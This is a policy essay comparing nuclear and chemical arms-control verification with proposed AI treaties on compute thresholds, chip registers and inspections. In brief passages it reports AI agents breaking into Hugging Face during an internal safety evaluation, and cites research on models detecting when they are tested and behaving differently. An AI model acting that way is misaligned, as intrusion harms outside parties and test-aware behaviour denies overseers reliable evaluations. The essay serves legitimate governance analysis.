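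A bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity of material, although people often take that figure for the minimum, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The figure for low-enriched uranium is also odd, because one significant quantity of it can be enriched into roughly three of the more dangerous highly enriched uranium. At 20% enrichment, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 comes in 375 kilograms of uranium, which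 would yield about 80 kilograms at weapons grade.

The IAEA still uses the uranium values from its first glossary, published in 1980. Moore notes that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money, so its members argue over any change. The official number therefore depends partly on the budget. The number has remained usable because nobody has found a way to build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, and each additional bomb needs its own supply.

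### Chemicals: a list and a catch-all

Weight limits alone would not work for poisons, because industry uses many of them in enormous quantities. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The CWC therefore uses a general purpose criterion. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

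The rule starts from a prohibition and then makes exceptions, so inventing a new poison does not get around it. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the convention's lists. It was still a chemical weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* makes clear that the term covers any unlisted chemical intended for use as a weapon. Members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019, the first such amendment since the convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Chlorine is still unlisted, but OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces had used it as a weapon.

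According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. A chemical's place on them depends on how dangerous it is and on legitimate industry's need for it.

| List | Examples | Plants declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any production | Any declared facility |
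| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

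The amounts for the second and third schedules come from the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The same annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits each state to one tonne of first-schedule chemicals in total, for research, medical or protective purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare them. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains that factories making nothing on the lists are included because their equipment is versatile enough to make listed chemicals.

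States can disagree about whether a purpose is permitted. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas based on the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and its members took until December 2021 to vote that spraying such drugs into the air was inconsistent with that exception.

### What an AI treaty could measure

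Training compute is the favourite of treaty drafters, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, the sum is:

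6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two-thirds of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the rule harder to apply. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, which is the correct method, gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25. Unless a treaty specified the method, a company and an inspector could disagree about whether a model exceeded a threshold.

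*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement in full. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a government would have to report the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and many of them were free to download. Training the 70-billion-parameter model described above would take about six times the 10^24 limit.

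Other drafters have chosen very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. It reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues set the level for an outright ban at 10^25 FLOP, while separate proposals by Miotti and the physicist Anthony Aguirre set it at 10^27. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the harshest critics of the IAEA's plutonium figure want to divide it by eight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and cite this as a reason to set the limit low.

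A treaty could also control the chips. A finished model contains no reliable record of how much computation was used to train it, so a limit on training is hard to enforce without knowing who has the hardware. Chips are physical objects, but Scher and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates AI chips from others, so their draft measures the combined speed of a group of chips. Any group faster than 16 H100s combined (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility.

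The figure of 16 makes sense when compared with the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed (989 trillion operations a second each, in the 16-bit format common in AI) perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do some training that inspectors ought to have seen, but it would take years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast, and 50% utilisation, which shortens the times to 7.3 days and two years.

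Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, since those are what people worry about, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model comes too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building it. Tests can also miss capabilities that someone else could draw out with better prompts or tools. The draft does define superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors could not test for that. It therefore adds a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

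Finally, a treaty could restrict how AI is used. The EU's AI Act, which also has a compute threshold, already bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A rule about use applies where the harm occurs and doesn't restrict harmless users. But enforcing it means supervising millions of people instead of a few companies, and many of those people can run a model on their own machines.

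### AI as software, and as a technology for everything

Frontier training requires buildings full of chips, so the objection that governments can track uranium but not software is weak there. The objection is much stronger for finished models, because anyone who trains or steals one forbidden model can copy it without limit. A state that diverts one significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, gets roughly one bomb and needs more plutonium for the next.

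The 16-chip cluster would need more than thirty years to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Running a copy takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so in theory the same chips could start at once and produce some 45,000 tokens a second. A limit on training therefore protects people only until the first serious breach. Scher and colleagues accept this, and they want to stop early partly because, once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control the running of models, which calls for more intrusive measures.

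Another objection is that AI is general-purpose, since the same model can check a contract or help write malicious software. Röhrlich's point that states negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses is a good reply, and the details of the rules support it. The official boundary of 20% enrichment comes late in the process, because by then the plant has done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and the NPT bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons because a nuclear device for digging canals is physically a bomb. Standard safeguards agreements also let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel military submarines.

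The list of controlled materials is a legal choice. Neptunium and americium can both sustain fission, and the IAEA notes that americium may be usable in an explosive device. The agency's Statute does not list either as "special fissionable material", so the agency monitors them under a separate arrangement.

An AI treaty could likewise work without a natural boundary between safe and dangerous systems. Nuclear negotiators could argue about where to set the limit on enrichment, but everyone could measure it and agreed that more of it brought a state closer to a bomb. Compute would be a less reliable measure for AI negotiators. More compute has usually meant a more capable model, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling.

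### How compute thresholds erode

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 10^23 in two years, and the undeclared 16-chip cluster could finish it in under seven months instead of five years. After five years, a run just inside the limit would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute required about sevenfold.

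Developers have other ways to stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model after training, and using more compute when the model answers. The last, known as inference scaling, lets the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In the paper's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might gain an ability this way that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. None of the existing regimes the paper surveys attaches any duty to inference, the running of a finished model.

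*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do. That would be hard to turn into a treaty limit. A training run ends, so its total compute can be capped, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and even a popular homework helper would eventually exceed any cap on the total. A cap on the compute used for each task would make more sense, but it would require a definition of a task.

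Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get similar abilities for much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses it alongside fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Distillation is a more serious problem for a licensing system than for a ban, because licensed companies could train new very large models for others to distill, while a ban would leave only today's models to copy.

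One reply is that the threshold only has to help regulators decide where to look. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. The chemical regime uses quantities in this way, so a factory that makes 31 tonnes of phosgene has to fill in a form but is not accused of wrongdoing. An imperfect filter wastes some effort and misses some cases, which is tolerable as long as the treaty has other ways to catch them. MIRI's draft uses its threshold as more than a filter, because crossing 10^24 is itself the offence.

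Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that better algorithms help the biggest developers too. The largest training runs will probably still produce the most capable models, so a threshold can keep identifying those models even after models below it gain older abilities. This is a good answer for someone who mainly fears superintelligence, but it does little about biological weapons, because a model that can help make one is no safer once better models exist.

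Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but only for a while. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips and training spread across many sites. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and hope to confine them to the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. That seems harder to achieve the more AI systems do the research themselves. The NPT has no comparable rule and lets its members study nuclear physics freely, because no discovery has removed the need for fissile material. A compute treaty that must also restrict research loses much of the simplicity that made controlling compute attractive.

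### Would a ban by purpose work better?

For deliberate misuse, a version of the general purpose criterion would suit AI better than any numerical threshold, because it would not erode in this way. A rule against training, holding or running a model in order to make biological weapons would mean the same after ten years of better algorithms. It would cover a small distilled model as well as a huge one, much as the CWC covered Novichok before anybody listed it.

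Proving what an AI model is intended for would be harder than proving it for a chemical. If an inspector finds a tonne of a nerve-agent ingredient at a factory that makes nothing requiring it, that is good evidence of the owner's intent. A general-purpose model provides almost no such evidence, because a doctor and a poisoner can use identical copies and each needs only one. Specialised models provide more evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The chemical schedules similarly set lower limits for more suspicious substances.

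The criterion fails when nobody intends harm. OpenAI was running an internal safety evaluation, a legitimate purpose, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The companies trying to build superintelligence also say they want to cure diseases and make people richer, and they may well mean it. If the danger is that developers lose control of what they build, their intentions don't matter. A compute limit is crude, but it applies to well-meaning developers too.

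An AI treaty could still copy the criterion's structure, with a general prohibition and exceptions that the developer has to justify. Large training runs would be illegal unless the developer could show that the system was safe, which is close to what Bengio proposed to the Security Council. MIRI's draft already contains some of this. It treats unauthorised projects as dangerous by default, and its exemptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology function as permitted purposes. The main weakness of this approach is that AI researchers have no agreed way to show that a highly capable system is safe, whereas chemists know how to measure toxicity.

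Even a well-written ban needs numerical thresholds. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins by purpose, much as the CWC does with chemicals, but has no declaration thresholds or inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. An AI treaty would therefore also need a compute threshold, if only to decide which data centres inspectors visit. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, that threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep covering models with the same abilities.

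## Counting nuclear material and counting AI chips

A threshold helps inspectors only if they can find out how much of the controlled item each country has. The IAEA tracks plutonium and uranium with a form of bookkeeping, and several AI proposals include similar records for chips. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but inspectors would learn much less from the count.

### The material balance

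Nuclear accounting starts with the company that runs the plant. It divides the site into material balance areas, which are zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. For each zone, the company records deliveries, shipments and losses, measuring plutonium in grams. It also has to record changes that happen when nothing is moved, since reactors create plutonium and some of it decays in storage. A national authority collects these records and declares them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against their own measurements. If a process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special balance area around it so that inspectors can concentrate on what goes in and comes out, and AI companies would probably want something similar.

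From time to time, usually once a year, the company measures everything it has. The IAEA calls the difference between the books and this stocktake "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a store opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 300, it should have 400 left. If the stocktake finds 397, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

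How worrying that is depends on the form of the material. A store of sealed fuel assemblies contains separate objects that inspectors can count, so its MUF should be zero and any other result needs an explanation. Plants that handle liquids and powders almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks inside pipes and filters. Their MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% of the material at an enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% at a waste store.

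### The error at a large plant

One per cent is a lot of plutonium at a large plant. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

Lyman (2005) makes this comparison in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and explains why the real detection limit is higher still. The 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, the typical size of an innocent error, and inspectors do not want to accuse a country over an error that size. If they raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, innocent errors will set it off 5% of the time. A real loss must then exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time. The smallest loss they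 can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho in 1990, using a slightly lower throughput.

More frequent stocktakes would help, because the error grows with the amount of material that passes through between them. Rokkasho would process about 154 kilograms of plutonium in an average week, and 3.29% of that is only 5 kilograms. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have developed near-real-time accounting, which estimates the contents of the equipment while it is running but is somewhat less accurate.

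Lyman, a critic of the industry who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes some large discrepancies. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai, also in Japan, could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its equipment and measure the powder stuck inside, but the operator refused until an outside group made the shortfall public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, the operator announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for. At the Thorp plant in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months.

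These cases can support either side. The accounts were far too slow to warn of a theft in time. But at Thorp the accounting staff were the first to notice anything wrong, and several safety instruments were not working. In both cases, nearly all of the plutonium turned out to be still on the site.

### Seals and cameras

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report on the Rokkasho plant by Ehinger and Johnson (2009), acknowledges that planners always knew measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity there. The IAEA therefore also checks that the plant is operating as its owner declared. Inspectors can seal a container after measuring it, and they do not have to measure it again if the seal is intact on their next visit. Cameras serve the same purpose for rooms and storage ponds. A thief would have to avoid the cameras as well as keep the loss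 within the measurement error.

At Rokkasho this took about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems. Radiation detectors in the unloading canals can show whether spent fuel is going in or out. Inspectors also helped calibrate nearly a hundred tanks. They share an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities so that they do not have to send every sample to Austria.

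Ehinger and Johnson report that adding tamper protection to equipment that lacked it was expensive, and that inspectors spent a great deal of time reviewing camera footage. Their main advice is to involve the inspectorate while a plant is still being designed, since adding data cables to a finished one is nearly impossible. AI companies are building their largest data centres now, with no treaty inspectorate to consult.

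### A register of chips

For accounting purposes, a chip is more like a sealed fuel assembly than a tank of plutonium solution, because it can be counted rather than measured. A data centre that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sends away 5,000 should have 115,000. If inspectors count 114,200, then 800 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. Some of the 800 may be broken chips that staff discarded without recording it, but the owner would have to show that.

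*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system could work worldwide. One of the team belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and the paper calls the whole scheme a "pause button". Chip makers would register their factories and report how many chips of each kind they produce and who buys them. Each chip would get a unique cryptographic identifier at the factory. A central database would record its owner, location, declared use and every later transfer. Auditors would compare the database with factory output, customs documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies, and visit some sites without warning.

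Counting AI chips is easier than it sounds because few factories can make advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 able to make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the most advanced production. A register covering those factories would include nearly every new AI chip from the day it was made. Large clusters are also conspicuous. The chips alone in a cluster of 10,000 H100s can draw 7 megawatts, and infrared images taken from a distance can show the heat from an undeclared data centre. However, electricity use does not show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation, and the paper found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

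Chips sold before the register opened would be harder to cover. The balance formula starts with an opening stock, which for these chips would depend on what owners declared and on whatever sales records the makers had kept. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that companies make millions of high-performance chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses.

### How many chips to check

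Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose that 1% of the chips on the register are not where their owners say they are. A chip picked at random then has a 99% chance of being in the right place, and the chance that 300 random picks are all in the right place is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

If 1% of the chips are misplaced, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number is almost the same whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or a hundred million. When the misplaced share is small, dividing 3 by that share gives roughly the number of checks needed for a 95% chance.

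But 1% of a large register is a lot of chips. If it listed 10 million, 100,000 could be missing, ten times as many as would be needed to reach the European Union's training threshold in about a month. Finding smaller losses takes many more checks:

| Chips missing from a register of 10 million | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |
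| 16 | 1.7 million |

Three thousand checks a year seems feasible for an international agency, so sampling could make it risky to divert enough chips for a large training run. Sampling could not enforce a limit as low as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft, because inspectors would have to examine about a sixth of the world's chips. A treaty with that limit would depend on intelligence agencies and informants to find small clusters.

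The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose the serial numbers themselves and can always tell whether they have found the right chip. It also covers only registered chips, because inspectors draw the sample from the register. They could improve on simple random sampling by borrowing a practice from the IAEA, which sorts similar items into groups, called strata, and plans its samples for each group. Chip inspectors could likewise check small owners with patchy records more often than a cloud company that has passed every audit.

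### How well governments track chips now

The closest thing to a trial of chip tracking is the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but they do not amount to a register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to confirm where a chip is once the buyer has it.

Some chips have been diverted. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 involving Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, $300 million would buy just under 10,000 chips. That is a tiny share of the millions that companies make each year, but it is about the size of the cluster that could reach the European threshold in a month. The cases include only discovered smuggling, so their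 total is a minimum. The evidence can therefore support both Belfield's earlier view that diversion is relatively small and the worry that it is large enough to matter.

Records of ownership can also go out of date without any smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and later leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia. A register that recorded only the first buyer would be wrong about those chips, and one that recorded sales but not leases would miss some of their users.

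Other recent reports concern the organisations responsible for the checks. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials found gaps in Nvidia's vetting of its customers. Fifteen security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Justice Department on 17 November, asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The letter does not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a source alleges that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", the department that enforces the controls, and that its investigators turned to the FBI instead.

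If that allegation is true, better serial numbers would not have helped, because the investigators already had cases but lacked support from their superiors. One reason to prefer an international inspectorate is that it would have no chip exports to protect. It would still need national customs officers and police to act on what it found.

### What a chip count leaves out

Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know what the chips had computed. Ten thousand chips look the same whether they are running a chatbot, modelling the climate or training a forbidden model. Once that model is trained, someone can take a copy of its weights out of the building, and the count will still show no chips missing. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, which may make a theft somewhat easier to notice, but unlike nuclear material, they give off no radiation that border guards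 could detect.

Some researchers therefore want the hardware itself to provide evidence of what it has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on computing, according to how close each one is to working. The ratings are one author's reading of the published research. These are the main examples:

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, analysis of trade data, site inspections |
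| Near-term, with more engineering | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip, proof of training, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Large training runs that start only when several parties have approved them cryptographically |

Location software is one of the more promising methods. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. One estimate in the paper is that such a system, with a few dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million over several years. It could confirm that a chip was on the right continent,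 but could not identify the building it was in.

A meter on the chip would count the operations the chip performed. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for debugging rather than for inspections, where the owner may want to hide the true count. Proof of training would go further. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the training data, and an inspector would rerun a short stretch of the training to check whether one saved copy led to the next. Nobody has yet built a version of proof of training that is both provably secure and practical for a frontier model.

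The paper proposes hardware that shows evidence of tampering, on the expectation that no chip would withstand a government with its own semiconductor laboratory. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle. They show inspectors whether somebody has opened a container, but do not prevent anyone from opening it.

The paper's main finding is that the methods a treaty most needs are generally the least developed. Site inspections are an important exception because they suit a treaty well and can be used now. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. It also suggests that the concentration of chip making, which gives governments the leverage to require such features, could start to erode between 2032 and 2036.

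Better algorithms make the delay a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.5 × 10^20 after eight years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in seven hours. The trend may well not last that long, but by the time meters arrived in the mid-2030s, most of the runs worth counting could be small. Inspections and a register would do more good in the next few years, even though they provide weaker evidence.

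### Nothing like an isotope ratio

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises a more basic objection to an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can measure physical facts that bear directly on what a plant is doing and are not a matter of opinion. For example, they can wipe dust from a surface at an enrichment plant, and a laboratory can measure how much of the uranium in it is uranium-235. In January 2023 the IAEA found particles at Iran's Fordow plant enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran said that the particles were an accident.

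Rost argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Tests can miss dangerous abilities, and some models can detect when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and behave differently. People testing a very capable model may also have to understand subjects in which the model outperforms them, a problem that nuclear inspectors do not face with centrifuges.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because the IAEA cannot prove a negative either. Clean dust samples from one plant do not rule out a secret plant elsewhere, and Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that it could not be sure of finding every undeclared activity. Inspectors can still reach a firm conclusion about the plant they are inspecting, but nobody can yet do so about an AI model.

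A treaty based on compute avoids much of this difficulty because chips and electricity are as measurable as uranium, but the difficulty returns when inspectors find a violation. If 8 kilograms of plutonium is missing, governments know that somebody may have enough for a bomb. If 800 chips are missing for a year, governments can calculate the most computing the chips could have done, but they would have to guess what a model trained on them could do.

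## Inspecting weapons plants, chemical factories and data centres

Inspectors have to enter a building to check what its owner has declared, and governments often disagree about how much they may see. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

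### The IAEA before and after Iraq

Under a standard safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors visit the sites where a state says it has nuclear material. Before 1991 they went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared fuel in order. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been working on enrichment for years, partly in other buildings on the same site. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

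The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state may accept or decline. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places to look for undeclared activity and wipe surfaces to collect dust. They may also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country.

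More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. Iran signed one but never ratified it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 because an opposition group revealed it. Routine visits had uncovered neither this work nor Iraq's programme, which a war exposed.

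The agency can also demand a "special inspection" if it thinks a state's information is inadequate. It demanded one from North Korea in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT, a decision it then suspended. The IAEA has not demanded one from an unwilling state since.

### Chemical factories and the challenge inspection

The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and nearly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection. The average plant would therefore be inspected about once every twenty years, though riskier plants are visited more often. Inspectors tour the site, check the records and confirm that nobody is making the most dangerous chemicals there. Costanzi (2023), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, thinks that some of this effort is wasted. Textile plants that use certain flame retardants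 are inspected because those retardants belong to a listed family of chemicals, although the retardants seem to have no role in making nerve agents. An AI treaty that covered every large group of chips would similarly send inspectors to many weather-forecasting centres.

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting member nor the member to be inspected can vote. The requesting member may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report will record the refusal. If the council later decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider charging the requesting member for some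 of the cost.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The convention's verification annex then gives it up to 108 hours to let them onto the site, while the two sides negotiate the exact boundary and monitor vehicles leaving. This total delay of up to five days is acceptable for chemical weapons because nerve agents leave traces in pipes and soil, but a company could delete a forbidden AI model in minutes.

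### Managed access

Negotiators accepted inspections this broad only because the host can limit what inspectors see, under a procedure called managed access. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty that allowed inspections of suspect sites at very short notice and with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry about their own secret sites. Managed access came out of practice inspections that Britain had meanwhile been holding at its military bases, where staff learned to satisfy inspectors without showing them everything.

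The annex allows a host to remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. The host can also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions in some other way. For example, inspectors might suspect that a covered object in a hangar is a tank of nerve agent, while the host says it is part of a secret aircraft. The host could keep the cover on but let them measure the object and wipe its surface for traces.

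The Additional Protocol has a similar provision, and the IAEA has also made such arrangements outside the protocol. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it had to protect its technology. After some months of argument, the agency agreed to inspect the pipes and valves without seeing the machines. It could accept this because it mainly needed to know how much uranium went in and came out.

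Managed access also requires national law, since a treaty does not by itself let foreign inspectors into a private factory. Australia's act (Australian Government, 1994) provides for managed access and for facility agreements, which settle the rules for a particular site in advance. It also makes interfering with monitoring equipment an offence. The less accommodating American law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give, and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Congress would also be tempted, probably more strongly, to limit inspections under an AI treaty.

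### Why no state has asked for one

In almost thirty years, no member of the convention has requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that a request is a public accusation. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accused can retaliate with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused used its five days to hide the evidence, it can say that they have cleared it.

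Governments have also had milder options. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 members used a clarification procedure in October 2021 to put questions to Russia, which had ten days to respond and replied with questions of its own. In Syria, the OPCW set up special missions to examine the government's declaration and investigate reported attacks. The missions produced a lot of evidence but did not find everything. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained there, according to an overview by NTI, an American non-profit organisation.

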